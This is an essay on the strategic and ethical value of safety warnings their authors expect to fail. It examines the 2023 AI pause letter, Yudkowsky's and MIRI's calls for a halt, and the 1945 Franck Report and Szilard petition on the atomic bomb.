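# The strategic value of safety warnings their authors expect to fail

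## What is a warning that its author expects to fail?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Elon Musk signed it. By June no company had paused, and Musk told a technology conference in France, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause." He had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

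The pause letter was a *call for restraint*, a public demand that developers or governments stop, delay or limit a technology. The call becomes an *unheeded warning* when nobody meets the demand in the period it names or soon after. The restraint itself, if it came, would be the warning's *direct effect*. Anything else the warning brings about is an *indirect effect*, such as a change in public opinion, a law several years later or a new line of research. An unheeded warning can still have indirect effects, though people naturally judge it a failure, and a waste of effort or a pose if its author expected the refusal. Whether a warning is worth issuing when its author expects a refusal depends on how real those indirect effects are and what harm comes with them.

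### Expected, predictable, or just unsuccessful

A warning whose author expects it to fail is easily confused with one whose failure outsiders can predict, or one that simply failed. The pause letter is all three, depending on whom one asks.

Musk only signed the letter; the Institute's staff wrote it. But Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Institute, has said much the same. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, found that almost none of the early signatories who answered their questions had signed with much hope of one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was also doubtful. In the week the letter came out, he said it was "not fully clear to me how you would do something like that today" (Fortune, 2023).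 He also called it a collective action problem, meaning that no company wants to stop unless its rivals stop too. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the same week, describes a pause by the racing companies as "the central hope". Someone who signed with that hope also signed a warning that went unheeded.

An author's expectations matter for judging the author's motives and honesty, but much less for judging the warning's effects. A senator or a student who read the letter in March 2023 could not have known Musk's private forecast, so it did not change the letter's effect on their views, at least until Musk announced it at a conference. Sincere warnings that failed are therefore useful evidence about warnings whose authors expected them to fail, because the audience sees the same thing in both cases.

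Outsiders' predictions are separate from the author's, but they can change how the audience responds. Officials who think a demand is impossible may ignore it, or may feel free to applaud it because they don't expect to have to act on it. Whether a warning failed is known only afterwards, and hindsight makes most failures look predictable. Tegmark and Musk were both speaking after the companies had carried on, when "I never expected it" is the more comfortable thing to say.

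An author may call for restraint, expect a refusal, and get the restraint anyway. Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and the Future of Life Institute cited that precedent in defence of its letter.

### The demand and the purpose

A warning's demand is what its author asks for in public, and its purpose is what the author hopes to gain by asking. Musk demanded a six-month pause, but by his own account his purpose was to have his opinion on record. Tegmark told Albergotti that his key goal was to "legitimize" a worry people already had, so they would feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He considered the letter an overwhelming success by that standard, though its demand had failed completely.

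People can also do what a warning demands in a way that defeats its purpose. This would have happened if every AI company had stopped training for six months, spent the time buying chips, and then started again at twice the speed.

Still, it is risky to judge a warning by whether it achieved its author's purpose. Musk achieved his as soon as he signed the letter, whether or not it did anyone any good. Starting a conversation is a harder test, but an author who names the goal six months later can pick something that has already happened. It is safer to judge a warning by what it changed, intended or not.

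### How a failed demand might still have effects

There are at least five routes by which an unheeded warning could do some good, and each of them can also run backwards.

A public warning can change opinion and norms. Many people privately worry about a technology but keep quiet because they expect ridicule. When well-known people voice the worry in public, the quiet ones learn that others share it and begin to talk, and politicians notice that they can raise the subject without looking foolish. This was roughly Tegmark's theory of the pause letter.

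The last step in that chain is a shift in the *Overton window*, the range of policies that a politician can support in public without voters dismissing them as extreme. Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. The center gives the example of Prohibition. Federal law once banned alcohol in the United States, but virtually no American politician would propose a ban today. Brown, writing on an Oxford ethics blog, explains that Overton thought a think tank's job was to move the window rather than to argue directly for particular policies. Much the same reasoning supports making a demand that nobody will meet. But the Mackinac Center also holds that the window mostly moves through slow changes in values, which are hard for anyone to steer. If so, a single letter can do little to move it.

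People can agree with a warning without caring much about the issue. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. For example, in a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But in a poll published by The Argument, an American magazine, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter thought it could drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as an important issue. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first in Gallup's late October list of voters' priorities, reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). So a warning could persuade people and still give politicians little reason to act. It could also make people think more about a technology without persuading them of the author's view.

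This route has the opposite effect when the danger does not arrive on schedule. People remember the alarm and trust the next one less, which is called the *false alarm effect*. If hundreds of experts ask for a pause and every company carries on, onlookers may also conclude that nobody *can* stop. In the same interview, Tegmark complained of a "disturbing defeatism" about superintelligent AI. He did not blame the letter for it, but such a public failure could plausibly add to it.

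The next route depends on contrast. Somebody who only wants safety tests looks moderate next to somebody who wants to halt the training of large models altogether. This is an example of what scholars of social movements call the *radical flank effect*, in which a movement's radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate groups. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes both directions. A group that wants to end all eating of animals might make a group that wants kinder farms look reasonable, or it might make both look unreasonable through guilt by association.

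Radicals, though, can have a *radical agenda* (extreme demands), *radical tactics* (extreme methods of pressing demands, such as blocking traffic or destroying property), or both. The pause letter combined a fairly radical agenda with about the mildest tactic there is, so research on blockades may be of little help in understanding open letters.

An unheeded warning could also contribute to later regulation. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments take up a policy when three things come together: a problem that people recognise, a worked-out proposal, and favourable politics. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe the resulting *policy window* as often fleeting. Attention tends to move on before anybody can draft a solution from scratch, so it helps to have a draft ready, and an earlier warning could be the reason one exists.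 For example, a warning might prompt hearings and a bill on AI testing that sits in committee for three years, then passes within weeks of an AI system knocking out a hospital network.

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews research by Thomas Birkland, who found that a crisis such as an accident does not automatically create an opportunity to change policy. That depends on whether the public already takes an interest in the area, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. An unheeded warning might plausibly leave behind the public interest and the organised groups. But it might just as easily organise the opposition, since the companies that refused to stop now know what their critics want and can lobby against all of it. The warning also uses up attention. Mollman reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company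 Cohere, called the debate about extinction "an absurd use of our time and the public's mindspace". Gomez has an obvious interest, but somebody with no shares in an AI company could also object that a demand legislators will never meet takes time away from demands they might meet.

A public warning can lead to safety research without any legislator acting on it. Students and funders learn from it that a problem is unsolved and that serious people think it important. Some of them take it up, and years later developers have safety methods that they would otherwise have lacked. But calling a technology dangerously powerful may also attract people who want to build it. Within days of publishing its letter, the Future of Life Institute was answering the charge that it was fuelling "AI hype" and the worry that a pause would let other countries catch up. It replied that six months was too short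 for that. Catching up is a danger when a warning is only partly heeded, so that only the careful developers stop.

The last route, the one Musk named, is that others can later cite a dated public statement, either to show that a danger was foreseeable or to hold the signatories to their word. Authors do not control who cites it. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live blog on Musk's court fight with OpenAI, describes a lawyer asking Musk why he had signed the letter without disclosing that he was setting up his own AI company. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter".

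### What would count as having worked

A warning counts as having worked here if it led to some good outcome that would otherwise have been absent, weaker or later. A law that would have passed anyway does not count unless the warning made it pass sooner, say by two years, or made it stronger, for example by making inspections compulsory instead of voluntary. The same test applies to harms. If the public would have lost trust in experts regardless, the warning did not cause that loss.

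The test depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the warning. For example, in the week of the pause letter, UNESCO called on governments to put its ethical framework for AI into practice. The Future of Life Institute counted this among the letter's results, writing that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter". But UNESCO's member states had endorsed the framework in November 2021, as its director-general pointed out in a statement quoted by Fox News, so the letter, published sixteen months later, cannot have caused the framework. The letter may have brought UNESCO's appeal forward or won it more press, but finding out would require knowing what UNESCO had been planning to do that week.

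A more general difficulty is that people tend to issue warnings when concern is already rising. Simpson and colleagues describe the same problem in social movements, where radicals sometimes turn to drastic tactics *because* a moderate group is winning the public's attention, and observers may then credit the radicals with the moderates' success. The Senate hearings and opinion polls that Tegmark pointed to came after the pause letter, but also after OpenAI released GPT-4 that same month. A startling new product explains the senators' interest at least as well as the letter does.

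Even a direct effect is hard to rule out. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he believed it had slowed the companies somewhat by giving them cover to be cautious. He added that it was impossible to know whether "they would've rushed even faster" otherwise. If he was right, the letter achieved a little of what its signatories had asked for, even though its demand was not met.

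Judging a warning also requires deciding what to compare it with. Without the pause letter, the people who signed it might have said nothing, or they might have signed a request for mandatory safety tests. A letter can easily be better than silence but worse than a milder letter from the same people.

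## What did the authors expect, and was it honest to ask anyway?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause that would start immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". It added that if the labs could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium", which suggests that its drafters had at least considered a refusal.

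The letter asked the labs to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The rules had to be strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause would not cover other AI research. The letter also asked for a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research, among other measures. A politician who thought the pause was hopeless could therefore still find ordinary proposals in it.

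The drafters also used OpenAI's own words to support their demand. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced labs to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The drafters replied, "That point is now." They were asking OpenAI to do early what it had said it might eventually do, which makes the demand less outlandish than it looked once everyone had refused.

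Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the day the news broke. They included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, eminent AI researchers whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the draft. Some had a more direct stake, including Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generator company Stability AI, and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The Institute said most of the others learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign it.

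The number of signatures is uncertain. The Institute's copy of 5 May gives 27,565, while a student paper from the same month gives more than 50,000. The gap may partly reflect signatures that nobody had yet checked, since someone had shared the letter before its release and pranksters had added false names.

### What the signatories expected

The student paper is the best source on what the signatories thought they were doing. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They asked for a half-hour conversation and offered a questionnaire to anyone too busy to talk. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories from five continents, including retired academics, working researchers, law professors and chief executives.

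The letter's typical signatory had little hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed "would actually expect" one. Several signatories thought a pause was the wrong request. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, disagreed with both the request and the reasons for it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not share its more apocalyptic fears.

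The signatories Struckman and Kupiec studied all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast. They had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public.

For developers, the hope was that the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to delay. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the companies did not want to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop. A manager who wants to delay a product can more easily point to a thousand worried experts than to a private hunch. Perilli thought this was naive. He asked whether people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at almost any task, would "let a group of researchers or AI ethicists get in the way".

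Others meant the letter for governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. Perilli, who was pessimistic about the companies, thought the letter was the only way to get so much attention from regulators and the press. John Edwards, a retired professor at Aston Business School, doubted that governments understood technology except as a source of tax. Phillip Isola of MIT was more hopeful about the Biden administration: "They'll probably mess it up, but it's better than ignoring it."

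Joe Kwon and James Koppel were counting on indirect effects when they signed the letter. Kwon, a researcher who works on making models behave as expected, said he would be happy if it drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations "even if the moratorium failed". Koppel, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, said he would do a lot to convince one person to take its risks more seriously.

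The study has obvious limits, most of which its authors admit. It was coursework, and nobody peer-reviewed it. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and people with complicated feelings about the letter may have been keener to talk. The sample also leaves out everyone who declined to sign. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, when no lab had stopped, so a signatory who had hoped for a pause in March had a reason to remember hoping for less. Still, 37 people are enough to show that signing the letter did not imply expecting a pause, though too few to show what share of the tens of thousands of signatories did not expect one.

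Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, explained his low expectations to The Guardian (2023). He felt that many of the corporate leaders he had spoken to privately wanted a pause but "were trapped in this race to the bottom", and that no company could stop alone. But six months after the letter, he still wanted developers to stop building more powerful models until they could meet agreed safety standards.

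Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics who signed the letter, was less attached to the six-month pause. He told the Indian technology magazine AIM that it was neither realistic nor sufficient. In AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, he called it "something that we put on the table for concreteness, to get the discussion going". A demand chosen for that reason has to be definite and easy to repeat, but it doesn't much matter whether anyone meets it. "Six months" and "more powerful than GPT-4" fit in a headline. "Go more slowly and regulate" would have been closer to what many signatories believed, but newspapers would probably have ignored it.

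### Yudkowsky's and Soares's reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that spent two decades on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He is probably the best-known author of warnings he expects to fail, but he expects failure more firmly in some texts than in others.

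On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He was sincerely pessimistic, though the title was a joke. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarizes the post as three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan; people should therefore try to raise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to think of themselves as helping humanity die with dignity.

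The log odds of an event with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). In base 2, doubling the odds adds one unit, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. Measuring progress this way changes how the effort feels, because a person who can only raise a tiny chance slightly can still gain a unit. It doesn't change which action is best, since the log odds go up whenever the probability does.

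Yudkowsky wrote the post for people who already worried about AI. He wanted them to discuss the danger plainly, even if that frightened somebody, and to stop fooling themselves about plans that needed many lucky breaks. The post was not a call for restraint, since it did not ask any company or government to stop, but it does give a reason to issue a hopeless warning, which is that any improvement in the odds is worth something.

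Writing in TIME in March 2023, on the day the pause letter made the news, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He called the letter's six-month moratorium "an improvement on the margin" but said he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Under his proposal, states would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold and lower the legal limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

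The article is one of the clearest cases of an author asking for something he badly wants but does not expect to get. In it, he wrote that if his proposal were adopted, he and his partner would tell each other "that a miracle happened". Two days later he added a note saying that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal, and that he expected everyone to die.

He published partly out of honesty and partly for tactical reasons. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". He thought these people deserved to know how bad things were, and shouldn't be left thinking that a six-month moratorium would fix it. He also thought such a large demand could pass only if policymakers understood that their own children would die otherwise. A gentler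 description of the danger would have made the demand look mad. He also argued that countries should state in advance what would make them use force, because ambiguity about that had helped start both world wars.

Yudkowsky also wrote in the note that if a lot of people one day woke up and decided they did not want to die, a coalition of nuclear powers could act without waiting for every country to agree. He predicted that people would not make that decision, but if they did, a demand that had already been worked out and published would be available to them.

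Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed the pause letter that his colleague had declined to sign. The two held much the same grim view and both considered the letter's demand too small, but they disagreed about whether to endorse it.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. But he saw "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act after the release of ChatGPT and the debate that followed, so MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) described itself as more pessimistic about alignment and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about an international agreement to halt frontier AI. A year later, MIRI (2025) still saw trends in the field "increasingly pointing to disaster". An organisation can be less pessimistic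 about whether anyone will listen than about the technology itself, and whether its warning belongs in this discussion depends on its forecast about being heard.

Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a less clear case than the TIME article, because it makes a firm prediction about superhuman AI but not about politics. They still make a severe demand, for an international treaty under which nobody could own more than a handful of the best AI chips without monitoring, and which governments would enforce by military strikes if necessary. But the title is a conditional, and the last chapter argues for hope. They point out that many informed people in the 1950s expected a nuclear war, and that leaders avoided one partly because they knew they would not survive it themselves. They then tell politicians, journalists and ordinary readers what each can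 do.

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence came out a month after the book. It called for a prohibition on developing *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. Bengio and Wozniak signed again. New signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks; the Duke and Duchess of Sussex; and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

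Nothing in the statement indicates that its authors expected it to fail, and it has no deadline by which to judge it a failure. The pause letter specified a period, and by late September 2023 it was clear that the labs had ignored it. Companies also kept pursuing superintelligence after the statement, so in practice it went unheeded, but a signatory could have expected a prohibition to take ten years, and one year without one would not have proved that expectation wrong. The statement also asks for less than the word "prohibition" suggests. Russell, who signed both, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. It is easier to sign sincerely than the pause letter was, because people who disagree about how long a halt should last can still accept the two conditions for ending it.

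### Is it insincere to ask for what one does not expect?

A person can sincerely ask for something they expect to be refused. In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle set out the conditions for making a request properly. The speaker must believe that the hearer is able to do what is asked and, for the request to be sincere, must want the hearer to do it. Searle did not require the speaker to expect that the hearer will do it. A defendant who expects the maximum sentence, for example, can still sincerely ask the judge for mercy.

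Yudkowsky easily passes this test. So does Tegmark, who wanted the pause both before and after he failed to get it. The letter also follows the rule about asking people only for what they can do, even though Tegmark said no company could pause alone. It asked all the labs together, which could have stopped if each had trusted the others, and then governments, which could have forced them to stop.

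People can hope for things they don't expect, so Tegmark's forecast does not contradict the Institute's "central hope" that the companies would pause. But someone who read about that hope in March would probably have supposed that the Institute thought a pause had a reasonable chance. If a journalist had asked Tegmark that week how likely a pause was, he would have had to give a discouraging answer to be honest.

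Perilli is a harder case. He told the students that he did not "want OpenAI (or any other company) to stop doing what it's doing". He wanted regulators to be able to inspect how companies trained their models. He may have meant the companies' existing products, which the letter did not cover. Otherwise he signed a public request for something he did not want, which is insincere by Searle's test whether or not he expected anyone to comply.

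Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, thought this was typical. In *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 account of a debate on pausing AI, he called the letter "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it". He thought people had signed to show support for one of the positions it compromised between. The debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, though many participants had signed the letter.

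His first reason was that most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so a pause might delay nothing. Second, if it did delay something, chips would keep improving during the pause, and companies would make one large jump when it ended instead of several small ones that researchers could study. This is called *compute overhang*. Third, a pause that only the most careful companies obeyed would make those companies lose their lead. Some participants therefore wanted to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, some wanted it to last until a regulator was in place, others wanted a total stop, and one thought any pause would backfire.

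"Nobody" is an exaggeration. Struckman and Kupiec met signatories who wanted the pause itself. Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, thought it would give humanity more time to prepare, and one anonymous respondent thought almost any technology would have benefited from a six-month "cool-down". Alexander was also describing a debate among people who had thought about AI catastrophe for years and had their own detailed plans. But if even a large minority of signatories preferred some other policy, a legislator would have been wrong to read the letter as a thousand experts recommending a six-month pause.

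How much the letter misled people depends on what they take a signature to mean. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told the students that "you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this", and anyone who has signed a petition knows this. Within days, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that some signatories disagreed with parts of the letter. Every signatory in the students' sample agreed with the broader message that people who understand AI think companies are moving recklessly. Even Vardi, who disagreed with almost every line, valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market, and he floated regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear weapons. So the letter conveyed the signatories' alarm roughly accurately but was misleading about the remedy they preferred.

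The opposite complaint is that people who want a complete stop hide that goal by asking for something small. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and had signed the pause letter, made this complaint with a co-author who goes by "Gabe". They had met many people in AI safety who thought stopping AGI would be best but impossible. These people campaigned for weaker measures and kept quiet about the stop so that politicians would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe argued that concealing a belief in a way that "predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, even if every sentence is true.

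They also thought it was bad strategy. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company keeps building larger models but promises stronger safeguards as the dangers grow. When respected safety researchers endorse these policies in public and say only in private that everyone should stop, politicians conclude that the researchers think carrying on is fine. People then told Leahy and Gabe that they were a fringe minority. They wrote that anyone who feels trapped by the Overton window is helping to keep it in place.

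A commenter replied that a person might want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because $15 can pass. This is honest as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another, who had worked in animal advocacy, thought that no social movement would have made progress if it had refused to compromise. A third pointed out that people may not call for stopping AGI because they don't believe in stopping it, and worried that Leahy and Gabe's standard would lead to accusations of secret dishonesty where there was only "genuine disagreement". This is a serious problem because Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations that nobody else can check.

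The wage example is right about bargaining, but people also use an expert's warning to judge how serious a problem is. Voters don't rely on a campaigner's demand to learn how poor people are, but they do rely on scientists' demands to learn how dangerous a technology is. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient needs surgery but expects the patient to refuse. The doctor may recommend exercise as the next best thing, but if the doctor never mentions surgery, the patient will believe the illness is mild. Yudkowsky made this kind of objection to the pause letter, because asking for six months made it sound as if six months would be enough to solve the problem.

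The same page has an example from the US Senate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 a senator quoted this at a hearing and moved on to the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a researcher who had signed the pause letter, pointed out that Altman had not told the committee his worst fear. Altman then said that his worst fear was of causing "significant harm to the world". A senator could have thought he meant unemployment, but two weeks later Altman signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

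A compromise demand is honest if its author says somewhere easy to find that it is a compromise. Leahy meets that standard because he signed the request for a six-month pause while arguing in public that all progress towards AGI should stop. Nobody who looked him up would have mistaken the request for his full opinion. Vardi and Baeza-Yates told two students about their reservations, which the paper has since made public. It would have been better if they had published a paragraph of their own on the day they signed. That would have weakened the letter a little, which is presumably why organisers of open letters rarely ask for it.

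### Does announcing defeat bring it about?

If an author owes people an honest forecast, the forecast might do damage. It depends on what is stopping the companies from pausing.

Suppose pausing is worth 3 to a company if all its rivals pause too and 0 if they carry on, while carrying on is worth 2 whatever they do. If the company thinks its rivals will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average, so it should pause only if p is above two thirds. An organiser who predicts failure and so lowers the company's estimate from 70% to 60% prevents a pause that would otherwise have happened. Lowering it from 5% to 3% makes no difference, because the company would carry on either way.

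Now suppose the company would most like to carry on while its rivals pause, and values that at 4. It does best by carrying on whatever it believes its rivals will do, so no forecast would change its decision. Only a law or an enforceable agreement would. Tegmark's description of trapped executives who privately wanted a pause fits the first set of numbers, while Perilli's description of people chasing a once-in-a-lifetime prize fits the second.

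Predictions that the pause letter would fail probably did not cause its failure. Musk made his remark in June 2023, more than two months into the requested pause, and Tegmark gave his interviews as that period was ending. Google's chief executive had expressed his doubts in the first week, so the companies had very little trust in one another before either man spoke. Within days of the letter, Yudkowsky did predict failure, but for his own much larger proposal, which no government had been close to adopting.

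Supporters may be easier to discourage than companies. Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, and still found "dying with dignity" a depressing way to think about it. He preferred *play to your outs*, a phrase from card games that means working out which unlikely card could still win the game and playing as if it were coming. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues more sharply that the belief that everyone is virtually certain to die soon is wrong, would be very damaging if it spread among people working on the problem, and got more attention than it deserved because readers defer to Yudkowsky. If so, his predictions of defeat do more harm than the same words from somebody obscure. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. One reader of the 2022 post said it had persuaded them to work on alignment, and another said it was tantamount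 to giving up.

An author who expects a warning to fail can be honest without simply predicting defeat. "This will not happen" and "this will happen if enough of you insist on it" can both be honest summaries of a 5% chance, and the second gives the listener something to do. People can also make the demand itself conditional. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book invited readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people made the same pledge. Someone who is sure that the march will never happen can sign in good faith, because they would have to march only if they turned out to be wrong.

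## What became of earlier technology warnings?

The companies had already carried on when Musk and Tegmark said they had never expected a pause. A month before the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, wrote that he doubted his warning would work. Historians have had eighty years to look for the effects of his warning.

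### The atomic scientists in 1945

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first, but by June 1945 Germany had surrendered. According to the online history *The Manhattan Project*, Arthur Compton briefed staff at the project's Chicago laboratory on 2 June about the findings of the Interim Committee, a small group that advised the government on the bomb. Nine days later, seven of the laboratory's scientists, including Szilard, signed a reply.

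In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead by secrecy, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium. They expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon, unless governments agreed on international control. The only other protection they could think of was to scatter America's cities and industries across the countryside. They thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

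The Franck Report argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan whether or not an international agreement to control nuclear weapons was possible. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it required, so the United States should first show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If it was not, an arms race was coming anyway, and the United States would do better to delay it by revealing nothing yet, not even in a demonstration. The report did not rule out bombing Japan after a demonstration, provided the United Nations and the American public approved.

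Four senior physicists, Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Interim Committee on the same question. In their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they wrote that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

Szilard then appealed to President Truman. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, an early version that he never submitted, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard rewrote it to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. This version, dated 17 July, gained 70 signatures in Chicago,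 eleven more than the first.

In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) had already explained to colleagues at other sites why they should sign the petition. "However small the chance" of influencing events, he thought it important that many scientists go on record against the bomb's use on moral grounds. Many Americans, he wrote, blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless. He argued that the scientists had even less excuse, because they risked only their superiors' displeasure, while the Germans would have risked their lives. And since the public did not know that the bomb existed, only people inside the project could object.

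This is an argument for protesting even if the protest achieves nothing. But in July 1945 Szilard thought he had a small chance of success, and he later remembered having none. Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* quotes his recollection that he had known "it would not be possible to dissuade the government". Authors' later accounts of what they expected therefore deserve some suspicion, including Musk's and Tegmark's.

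The petition never reached Truman. Howard Gest, a microbiologist who had signed a version of it at the project's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, used archival records to trace its route. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves's office delivered it to the office of the Secretary of War on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, and an assistant filed it. An officer later recorded the view that "no useful purpose would be served" by sending it on, since the proper authorities had already settled the question.

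Nichols had also sent Groves a poll of the Chicago scientists to show that they supported the military's plans. In the poll, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Nichols added these together and reported that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. But Gest points out that 72% had wanted some demonstration, in Japan or America, before full use. When a warning has to pass through the people it criticises, they can add their own commentary or withhold it.

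The Allies came close to meeting the petition's demand anyway. On 26 July they published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which promised Japanese soldiers a return to peaceful lives, and Japan's government did not accept them. The terms were arguably less detailed than Szilard wanted, and they mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the emperor's future. Truman had not seen the petition, so it cannot have been his reason for issuing them.

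Szilard also failed at first to get his petition on the public record. He tried to publish it after Hiroshima, but Groves had it reclassified as secret, apparently because readers might conclude that the scientists had disagreed among themselves. The Army did not release it until 1958. Somebody had also drawn up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. Szilard later wrote a story in which the Russians try him as a war criminal. He offers the petition in his defence, but the prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard had foolishly sent it through Groves.

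### From the petition to the test ban

A secret document cannot shift public opinion, so any early effect had to come through the people who wrote and signed it. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large part in running atomic energy. Scientists from the project's laboratories, including some of the signers, went to Washington to lobby against it and supported a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon. In August 1946 Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act, which put five civilian commissioners in charge.

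Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked the Army in January 1946 to declassify it for this campaign. The officer who handled the request noted that most of the report's contents were already public, and supposed that the scientists wanted to prove they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. The failed warning therefore has a documented link to the later lobbying, though the scientists used it more as a credential than as a source of ideas.

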